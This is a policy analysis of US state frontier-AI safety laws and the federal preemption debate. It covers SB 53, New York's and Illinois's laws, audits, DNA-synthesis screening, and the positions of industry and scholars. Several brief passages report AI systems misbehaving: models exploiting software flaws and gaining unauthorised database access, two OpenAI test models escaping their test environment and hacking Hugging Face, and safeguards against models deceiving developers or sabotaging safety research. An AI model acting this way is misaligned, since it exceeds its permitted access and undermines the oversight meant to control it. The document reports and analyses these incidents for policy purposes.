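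New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but this matters less than the table suggests because the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law covers more people than California's special section, though it does not require developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

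The main novelty in Illinois is the compulsory audit. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that they stay on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

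An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The engrossed bill does not require the auditor to test the model for dangerous capabilities or to decide whether the framework is good enough. An audit could therefore find that a company met all its duties but reveal little about whether its model is safe.

### SB 53's first year

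California had no official reporting system when SB 53 took effect. Mondaq reports that developers had to use interim contact details on the website of the Office of Emergency Services. The office has since opened a portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, where developers and the public can file reports confidentially.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards at that risk level to protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

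OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself trigger those safeguards. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. If the attorney general sued and a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers misleading statements but not broken commitments.

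As of early December 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under SB 53 against OpenAI or anyone else. That is weak evidence that companies are complying. The attorney general may be investigating privately, may lack the specialists to judge such a dispute, or may see no violation. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws.

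The number of incidents that developers have reported is also unknown. California's public records law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower complaints. In January 2027, the attorney general must start reporting on whistleblower complaints, and the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised incident totals. Because so few developers are covered, the office may have to leave out details that would identify a company.

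A year with no incident reports would be hard to interpret, because frontier models could still have done things that California's emergency planners would want to know about. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Neither event necessarily counts as a critical safety incident. If a model broke into a company's database and caused $5 million in damage but hurt no one, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The report recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

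The report's contributors know the subject well, but some are involved in it themselves. One has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works for Anthropic.

### California's audit laws

California took up outside checks again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and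 sets rules for their independence and integrity.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits under it are voluntary for frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry should not "grade its own homework", but SB 53 and SB 813 together still allow a developer to do so.

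The laws could nonetheless help to ease a shortage of auditors. Few organisations know how to audit a frontier model, and a state cannot sensibly require audits until there are enough competent auditors. Illinois will need auditors from 2028, and firms that qualify in California may be able to do the work. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

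SB 813 may also address whether a company's safety promises are strong enough, which the Illinois audit leaves open. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined two kinds of audit. One would check whether a system complied with state law, and the other would assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could show that a company's promises were too weak even if the company had kept them. Its value would depend on who wrote the standard and how demanding it was.

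### Can a company set its own standard?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be inadequate as a federal law. It mainly objects that the act sets no minimum for what a company must promise in its safety framework. A company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. And SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use.

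An analysis by the California State Assembly largely supports this reading. It found that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York's amended act requires slightly more, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, but it does not set a minimum level of safety either.

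Defenders of the approach reply that a published promise is more reliable once a court can enforce it. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon a voluntary safety commitment and face little more than criticism. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings makes the related argument that structured disclosure produces the evidence a state would need to write better rules later.

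Each side is partly right. Suppose three developers each release a new model without having outside specialists test it for biological risks.

| What the framework promised | Has the developer broken SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Outside specialists will test every new model before release | Yes, and the attorney general need not prove that the model was dangerous |
| The company will carry out "appropriate testing" | Unclear; a court would have to decide what "appropriate" meant |
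| Nothing about outside testing of new models, because the company prefers to rely on its own staff | No |

The first developer made the most careful promise and is the only one in clear violation, so enforcing promises gives companies a reason to make vague ones. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a lot can depend on a single passage, even when a company has published a detailed framework. The first developer could also have avoided the violation by removing the promise before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification in time.

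Publicity has the opposite effect. Customers, insurers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks, and a developer that deletes a safeguard has to explain the deletion in public. This pressure works best on companies that already have a reputation for safety. It would have the least effect on companies that care little about their reputation, and those may be the ones that most need restraining.

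Law outside SB 53 also strengthens the reply, because the act leaves all other legal duties in place. If a developer promised nothing and its model then contributed to a disaster, victims could still sue for negligence, and the jury would compare the developer's conduct with that of a reasonable developer. Rivals' published frameworks would be useful evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But a negligence suit comes after the harm, and no company could pay full compensation for an engineered pandemic.

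The lack of verification is easier to fix than the lack of a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without a duty to admit outside auditors, California will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit addresses much of that criticism, but no state has yet set a standard for how safe a model must be before its developer releases it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also found SB 53 "foundational but limited", although its scores depend on the choice of the ten principles used to measure the law.

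Such a standard would be hard for legislators to set because researchers do not agree on how to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. A fixed test could become outdated or miss the danger. A more modest rule could require developers to reduce any substantial catastrophic risk that their own assessments identify. That would close the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes without requiring the state to choose tests in advance, but it might give companies a reason to assess risks less thoroughly.

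### Security measures that do not regulate models

A biological attack requires materials as well as instructions. An attacker who lacks a sample of a dangerous virus may have to order pieces of its DNA from a company that makes custom genetic material. The state has a chance to intervene at that purchase, even if the attacker got advice from an open-weight model that no developer can recall.

California's AB 1864, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment. According to the governor, companies must follow safety guidelines, verify their customers' identities and check what genetic material they are sending out, with polio and Ebola among the diseases of concern. In practice, screening software compares an order with the sequences of known pathogens, and an employee investigates any match. The customer's identity matters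 because a university virus laboratory could have a good reason to buy part of the Ebola genome, while a new customer with a residential address probably would not.

The law also protects people outside California, because a pathogen would spread across state lines. But an attacker can buy from a supplier elsewhere, or split an order between several companies so that no single piece looks suspicious. AI design tools can also produce sequences that work like a known toxin but differ enough from it to escape screening software. A requirement that covered every supplier would be much harder to evade, but no state can impose one alone.

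**State systems and utilities** are the main targets a state can defend against cyberattack. State regulators oversee the rates and service of privately owned electricity and water companies, so they can require security measures and let the companies recover the cost from customers. Many water systems belong to towns with small budgets and no security specialists. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. States can still require those checks under their own law.

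Cal OES runs California's cybersecurity centre and takes part in a national network through which state and local governments share warnings about attacks. It also receives incident reports under SB 53 and can pass them to other state agencies, so the reports can be used to warn others, separately from any penalties. If a developer reported that a frontier model had carried out a damaging attack on an industrial control system, Cal OES could tell water and power regulators what to look for.

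**Emergency planning** limits the damage when prevention fails, and it works whether or not AI played a part. Public health laboratories must recognise an unusual disease quickly, hospitals need spare capacity and protective equipment, and water utilities must be able to run their pumps by hand if their computers fail. Governors can also call on specialists. In July 2025 Minnesota's governor activated the National Guard's cyber unit after a cyberattack led St Paul to shut down many of its systems.

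A state can use procurement to influence companies that want its business. It could buy AI services only from developers that let outside experts test their models, or that tell customers promptly about security breaches. A 2023 executive order by Governor Newsom directed California's agencies to write purchasing guidelines for generative AI and to analyse the threats it posed to the state's energy infrastructure. Purchasing conditions can be stricter than a general law because no company has to accept them, but this also means they don't affect a developer that has no interest in selling to the state.

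### What powers a state has and lacks

States control much of what an attack would damage, but far fewer of the tools for detecting an attack in advance or deterring a foreign government.

| Task | What a state can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about a danger | Compulsory reports, whistleblowers, and the attorney general's power to demand records | Its own access to classified intelligence |
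| Test a model | Outside auditors and a small specialist staff | Large testing teams with access to secret information about weapons |
| Restrict a model | Penalties and lawsuits against companies that do business in the state | Export controls and sanctions |
| Stop an attacker | Police, state prosecutors and courts | Military force and diplomacy |
| Limit the damage | Control over utilities, public health agencies and emergency services | Federal stockpiles and borrowing power |

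CSIS describes two steps the federal government took in 2026. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model could find software vulnerabilities, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. No state could have issued that directive, and a state would struggle to hire people who knew how to test the same models for their usefulness in building weapons.

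Federal testing has its own weakness, because companies take part voluntarily. An executive order in June set up a framework for giving the government early access to models but did not make participation compulsory. A state can require reports by law, but it may not have the staff to make full use of them. SB 53 allows California to send incident reports to the federal government, which could combine them with intelligence that the state never sees. Information moves less reliably from the federal government to the states. Federal agencies give some state officials security clearances but decide what to show them.

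SB 53 also provides for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe AI. Researchers could in principle use it to study models independently of the companies, but the provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Even a well-funded cluster would not give the state access to a developer's unreleased models.

The states' greatest advantage is their authority over AI developers. Several leading developers are headquartered in California, under the jurisdiction of its courts, and nearly all want customers in the largest states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer might withdraw from one small state to avoid an audit, but it would lose far more business by withdrawing from those three.

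This authority depends on the company having staff, customers or assets in the United States. A foreign developer with none of these could release a dangerous open-weight model and ignore a judgment from a California court. The state would then have to rely on measures that do not require the developer's cooperation, such as screening DNA orders and securing its water systems.

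## Should states leave frontier AI to the national government?

Some legal scholars and technology investors argue that states should regulate only how people use AI within their borders and let Congress regulate the development of frontier models. Others agree that national rules would be better but disagree that states should wait for Congress to write them.

### What states would give up

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, distinguished between model-level, use-level and conduct-level regulation while California was still debating SB 1047. Ball was then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota. They wanted Congress to bar states from most model-level rules, such as developer licences, mandatory safety standards and, in most cases, liability for what users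 do with a model. States could still decide whether employers may use AI in hiring and set safety standards for the software their own agencies buy.

They concede that the three kinds of rule overlap, so even a narrow federal ban would displace some state rules on use. For example, a state that forbids companion chatbots to discuss suicide methods with children is regulating a use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply.

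Ball's position has shifted since then. The 2024 article suggested limiting the states' power to make developers liable, and *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, June 2025) still counted both Ball and Rozenshtein as supporters of a ban on state AI laws. But a federal statute that Ball drafted in 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would impose a transparency duty on frontier developers and rely on existing common law, such as negligence, to hold them accountable.

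### Do states have the expertise?

Ball and Rozenshtein criticised a version of California's SB 1047 that would have created a new state regulator and required developers to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty event. They doubted that California, with state pay scales and a budget deficit they put at $60 billion, could recruit the staff to oversee frontier models. They also argued that state legislators could not weigh safety against the strength of a strategically important industry without classified intelligence. A February 2026 opinion article, Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*, adds that states acting alone often have to rely on liability after the harm, because only the federal government has the expertise to prevent it.

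Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies that every regulator is short of resources, so this objection would apply to any law. The three frontier laws that states have since passed require less of a state than the 2024 bill did. Developers write their own safety frameworks, New York and Illinois charge them part of the cost of oversight, and Illinois makes them hire their own auditors. All three laws impose duties before anyone is harmed, so states are not limited to imposing liability afterwards.

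A lack of expertise limits what states can add to these laws. A court can tell whether a company published its framework on time without knowing much about AI. But whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is a technical question, and a legal minimum for model safety would raise many more. This is a good reason for states to keep their frontier laws simple, but a weaker reason to have none, especially while federal testers need a developer's consent to examine a model before release.

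### Do state laws create a patchwork?

Ball and Rozenshtein argue that the country needs a single strategy because developers have to sell one model to as many customers as possible to recover the cost of building it. They reject the idea that Congress could wait and step in only if state laws became too onerous, because AI companies make investment decisions years in advance and a delay of even a few years could have lasting effects on American competitiveness.

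Salib replied in June 2025 that no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, and that a single law would not create a patchwork. Other states could copy the first law more easily than write their own. These laws would also bind very few companies. SB 1047 and the version of New York's RAISE Act that Salib was defending applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and these developers can afford to write a safety plan.

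States did copy each other, but they started from California's SB 53, not from New York's bill as Salib had expected. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that similar bills were moving through the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts. But three states already have laws, so a fourth can no longer argue that its law would be the first, and the existing three differ on deadlines, registration and audits. lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, points out that a developer covered by both California's and New York's incident-reporting deadlines will work to New York's, which is shorter. New York has in effect set the deadline for these developers even when they are based in California.

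A company can meet the stricter of two deadlines, though doing so is a nuisance. A patchwork of laws is worse when one law requires what another makes difficult. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws do not appear to conflict in this way so far.

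Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, pointed to 1,200 of them as evidence of "50 states going in 50 different directions". But most bills fail, and most of those that pass place no requirements on AI companies. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, the Institute for Family Studies found that states enacted 276 AI laws between 2023 and 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. However, the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on developers, since one demanding law in California could burden them more than 30 mild ones elsewhere.

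### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

Ball and Rozenshtein consider their third argument the most fundamental. Most leading AI companies are in California, so its legislature could decide how much progress the whole country gives up for safety, even though most Americans can't vote there. They argue that a state shouldn't make this decision, but they don't claim that people who fear a catastrophe are wrong.

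Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, bases a similar argument on three principles he finds in the founding of the United States.

**National matters belong to the federal government alone.** Frazier counts anything that threatens the country's economic or political stability as a national matter, and argues that states gain no authority over such matters when Congress fails to act. That goes further than the usual rule, under which state law stands if Congress has not acted. One of Frazier's examples is contagion, but states have imposed quarantines since the founding, and in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the Supreme Court included quarantine and health laws among the states' powers.

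**A state's authority ends at its border, and all states are equal.** Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding, yet had no more right than Delaware to steer national affairs. Frazier notes that New York angered its neighbours by charging ships that passed through its waters. The comparison with SB 53 is imperfect, because New York profited at its neighbours' expense, while many of the companies that bear the cost of SB 53 are Californian.

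**Government rests on the consent of the governed.** People in other states did not elect the California legislators whose rules may change the AI they use. Salib responds that the frontier bills interfere very little with anyone's choices. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act prescribed a particular safety measure, so developers would have chosen the precautions that hindered innovation least. A court could still have found those precautions unreasonable.

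Congress has neither regulated frontier models nor told the states to stop regulating AI. Ball and Rozenshtein suggested in 2024 that Congress might be leaving frontier models alone on purpose. A bipartisan Senate roadmap had proposed $32 billion for AI research but had only asked committees to study when to require testing before release. If inaction counts as a decision, so does the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

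The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws was not an endorsement of state frontier laws. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) objected to the moratorium mainly because it lasted so long and threatened state laws on children's safety, privacy and mental-health chatbots.

### Can a developer train a different model for each state?

Frazier's most practical argument is that AI developers cannot train a separate model for each state. A training run can last months and cost up to billions of dollars, so a company can't run 50 of them. California can require that pork sold in the state come from humanely housed pigs because farmers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025) says that "a pig is a pig", but a model trained under one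 state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's.

This argument is strong against a state rule on training but much weaker against one that requires only disclosure. The table compares four kinds of rule, the first of which is invented.

| State rule | Must the developer change the model? | Can the developer comply in one state only? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave certain virus research out of the training data | Yes | No, unless it trains a second model |
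| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass death (RAISE Act, June 2025 version) | Only if it wants to release the model in that state | Often, by withholding the model there, but not if anyone can download it |
| Have an outside auditor check compliance every year (Illinois) | No | No, but one audit could serve several states |
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents (all three states) | No | No, but one framework can serve every state |

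A published framework may still affect the model indirectly, because a company that has to describe its safeguards in public may decide to improve them. Customers everywhere would then get a different product. But the company makes that choice itself, and supporters of disclosure would count the improvement as a benefit.

The model law in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) goes further than the training argument. It would bar states for three years from regulating "AI innovation", which covers design, training and release decisions, if their rules affected interstate commerce. States could apply for waivers, and the law would allow rules that had a trivial influence on a model's design, but only if they mainly affected use within the state. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, so the ban could well cover it, even though writing a report doesn't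 require retraining a model. Frazier can justify blocking such a law only on the principle that frontier AI is a national matter.

In the framework, Frazier does praise SB 53's regular review of its own definitions, which most state AI bills lack. In the testimony, Frazier also encourages states to require disclosure "in particular contexts".

### Was the alternative no law at all?

When legislators were considering the RAISE Act in June 2025, many of its critics agreed that catastrophic risk called for regulation but wanted a better, national law. Salib's main point was that these critics should oppose the state bill only if they could describe the better law and had reason to expect Congress to pass it. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Salib therefore predicted that the federal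 government would take no action on AI safety "anytime soon".

So far, the prediction has been right about legislation. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that makes frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The administration has done more than Salib expected by using existing powers, as in its June 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models. An executive order that month asked developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly provided for 90 days, but the White House shelved it after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*.

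On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
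- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord goes further than SB 53 on outside audits, which SB 53 leaves optional, but no one can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also names no auditors and sets no deadlines. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that every signatory already had controls of this kind, and that the accord committed them to less than several of them had publicly called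 for that month.

State law could make part of the accord enforceable. If a large developer copied the accord's promise of an outside audit into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and then skipped the audit, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The accord does not require companies to copy the promise, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

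A federal statute does not look imminent. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want AI regulation but notes that the president, who prefers a light touch, could veto any bill. None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Without the state laws, the United States would have entered 2027 with no statute written specifically to make frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

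### Who wants what, and why

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, would divide authority almost the same way as Frazier. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress lead in regulating model development, because models cross state lines, while states enforce their own laws against harmful uses. The firm invests in start-ups and argues that they can't absorb compliance costs as easily as large companies can. This objection is weak against SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

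The roadmap also proposes a national transparency standard that would require developers to disclose who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its licence terms. None of this concerns catastrophic risk. The roadmap would instead have a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. If Congress adopted a16z's transparency standard and displaced SB 53, developers would no longer have to publish the safety frameworks or send states the incident reports.

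The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators who favour limited government, cares less about which government regulates frontier models than about how much regulation there is. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) advises states to rely on existing law first, to target harmful conduct instead of the technology, and to ignore "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". ALEC's model Right to Compute Act, inspired by a 2025 Montana law, would let a state restrict the lawful use of computing only if the restriction was necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Risk management at critical infrastructure facilities would count as such an interest, so a state could still require a power company to plan for AI failures.

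The toolkit appeared in February 2026. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. So at least some of the dangers that frontier laws address are no longer hypothetical, though the hack was far from a mass-casualty event.

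Hodges and Cochrane, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, want states to compete. Under their proposal, the federal government and the states could each offer optional "AI charters". A company that met a charter's conditions on matters such as transparency and child safety would get some protection from lawsuits, and other states could not impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California would have to accept the Texas terms on those issues. Federal minimum standards would stop states from competing to offer the weakest charter. The plan respects state initiative, but Californians would live under rules made in Texas, which Frazier's principle of consent rules out.

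OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In a letter to Governor Newsom before SB 53 became law, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework modelled on the state frontier laws. The framework would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

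SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, and after the hack the company asked California to strengthen the act. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, then called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised to keep supporting state bills "until Congress acts". OpenAI still wants federal experts to handle highly technical reviews and national-security questions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

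The same article observes that a well-resourced developer already does everything required by the rules OpenAI proposes, while a smaller rival would have to build a department to comply. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the large developers' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors. OpenAI may want that advantage and also believe the rules are needed. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would remove much of the advantage over small rivals, whatever the company's motives.

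Anthropic had taken a similar position when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It said that frontier safety was best addressed at the federal level, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

**State politicians'** views on federal preemption of state AI laws cross party lines. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading federal preemption draft, according to *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, which favours a national standard. Senator Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, helped lead the effort. An earlier letter by Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, drew nearly 300 signatures (The Daily Upside). Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, however, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including one he had signed, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

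A legislator may sign a letter opposing preemption to protect a law on deepfakes or children's chatbots, without wanting state frontier laws. Legislators can also support both a state frontier law and a national one. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard.

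### Doug Fiefia's two positions

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, divides responsibility for AI policy much as Frazier does. At the December panel, he said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Yet he also sponsors a state bill on AI safety, under which AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

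The two positions are consistent if the division of labour is the long-term goal and the bill is a stopgap until Congress takes responsibility. Fiefia argues that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, and that state laws give Congress examples to build on. Fiefia also opposes the FRONTIER Act's proposed three-year bar on new state rules, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A bar that long would stop states from responding to dangers Congress did not foresee when it wrote the law.

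### Better national rules, or a reason to wait?

Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier make a good case that one national law would be better than 50 state laws, but that does not mean states should do nothing until Congress passes one. A national law would cover every developer in the country, draw on federal expertise and be written by representatives of voters in every state. Salib, Fiefia, OpenAI and Anthropic accept much of this case for a national law.

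The case for waiting also depends on a state law doing damage that would last even after Congress replaced it. Suppose a law brings the country a benefit of *b* a year and does harm of *c* a year, and Congress replaces it after *n* years. If *c* is larger than *b*, the state should not pass the law even if Congress never acts. If *b* is larger, the state should wait only if the law would leave behind harm greater than *n*(*b* − *c*). The longer Congress is likely to take, the greater that lasting harm must be to justify waiting.

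Ball and Rozenshtein argue that early rules could push investment onto the wrong path for years. This is plausible for a licence or a training standard, because companies would plan expensive models around it, and those models would outlast the rule. It is much less plausible for a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident, because a company could stop complying on the day a federal law displaced that duty.

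State laws may also affect what Congress passes and how soon. They could delay a federal law by making the problem seem less urgent, or speed it up by giving companies a reason to want a single standard. OpenAI's blueprint is some evidence for the second effect, since the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes it as a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. If those states had waited for Congress, OpenAI would have had no state frontier laws to use as a model.

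## Are state consumer and employment rules the ones that should give way?

Frazier and Andreessen Horowitz would let states regulate the use of AI and leave the development of frontier models to Congress. Since late 2024, Ball has argued that state rules on the use of AI can do more damage than rules on frontier models. A frontier law binds a handful of rich companies, but a law on discrimination, pricing or disclosure can bind any business that uses AI to make decisions about people, so it may do more to slow AI's spread through the economy.

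### Ball's case against impact assessments

Ball set out this view after the November 2024 election in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball warned more about laws modelled on Colorado's 2024 act, which requires risk-management plans and impact assessments, than about bills like SB 1047. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess. Ball accepts, though, that an assessment may make sense for a bank that trains a model on its old lending records, because those records may reflect past discrimination and the bank will use the model for only one purpose.

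Ball imagines a dentist who asks such a model to automate paperwork. Within a minute, the model also designs a pricing system that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent. New prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, so the dentist probably has to write an assessment first. But the assessment must say how the practice will use the tool, and the dentist can't know that before trying it. Ball expects "hundreds of thousands" of businesses to face this problem, and he expects many to respond by letting committees decide how staff may use AI.

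The example also shows why a state might want an assessment. Automated invoices alone would probably not need one, but software that sets what each patient pays could discriminate without the dentist noticing. Colorado replaced its act before any business had to write an assessment, so nobody knows whether businesses would have reacted as Ball feared.

### Ball's draft statute

Ball later proposed a bargain in which the largest developers would accept permanent federal transparency duties, and states could not place certain new obligations on AI developers for three years. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets out two duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

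- **Safety framework.** A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and when it would stop training or deploying a model.
- **Model specification.** A developer must publish how it wants its model to behave, which rules users cannot override, and how it protects children. This applies to language models designed mainly for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly US users whose products minors might foreseeably use.

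The spending test would cover some companies that SB 53's revenue test misses. Ball's example in Hyperdimensional is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but does not plan to release a product until it has built superintelligence.

The three-year bar covers four subjects. The state rules in the table are invented.

| Subject | Definition in the draft | A rule it would probably block | A rule it would allow |
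|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic pricing | Using AI to set, recommend or optimise prices or price-related terms | Developers may not train pricing models on location data | Shops may not use AI to charge more in certain neighbourhoods |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Disparate treatment or disparate impact when AI affects access to jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, healthcare, public accommodations or government benefits and services | Vendors must test hiring models for bias before release | Employers may not use a hiring tool that has a discriminatory effect |
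| Disclosure mandates | Duties to disclose an AI system's use, capabilities, limitations, or safety or impact assessments, or to label AI-generated content and interactions | Developers must publish safety test results before release | Employers must tell applicants that software ranked them |
| Mental health | Preventing, identifying, reducing or treating psychological harm from an AI system's design, operation or use, such as compulsive use or self-harm risk | Developers must test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm before release | Therapists may not use AI to diagnose patients |

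The draft gives the dentist much less relief from state rules than Ball's essay suggests. It blocks a state rule only to the extent that the rule regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and could even require the dentist to write an impact assessment.

However, the bar would affect state frontier laws, because "disclosure mandates" include safety assessments. It could displace the publication duties in SB 53 and similar laws. The text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so it is unclear whether states could keep enforcing existing laws.

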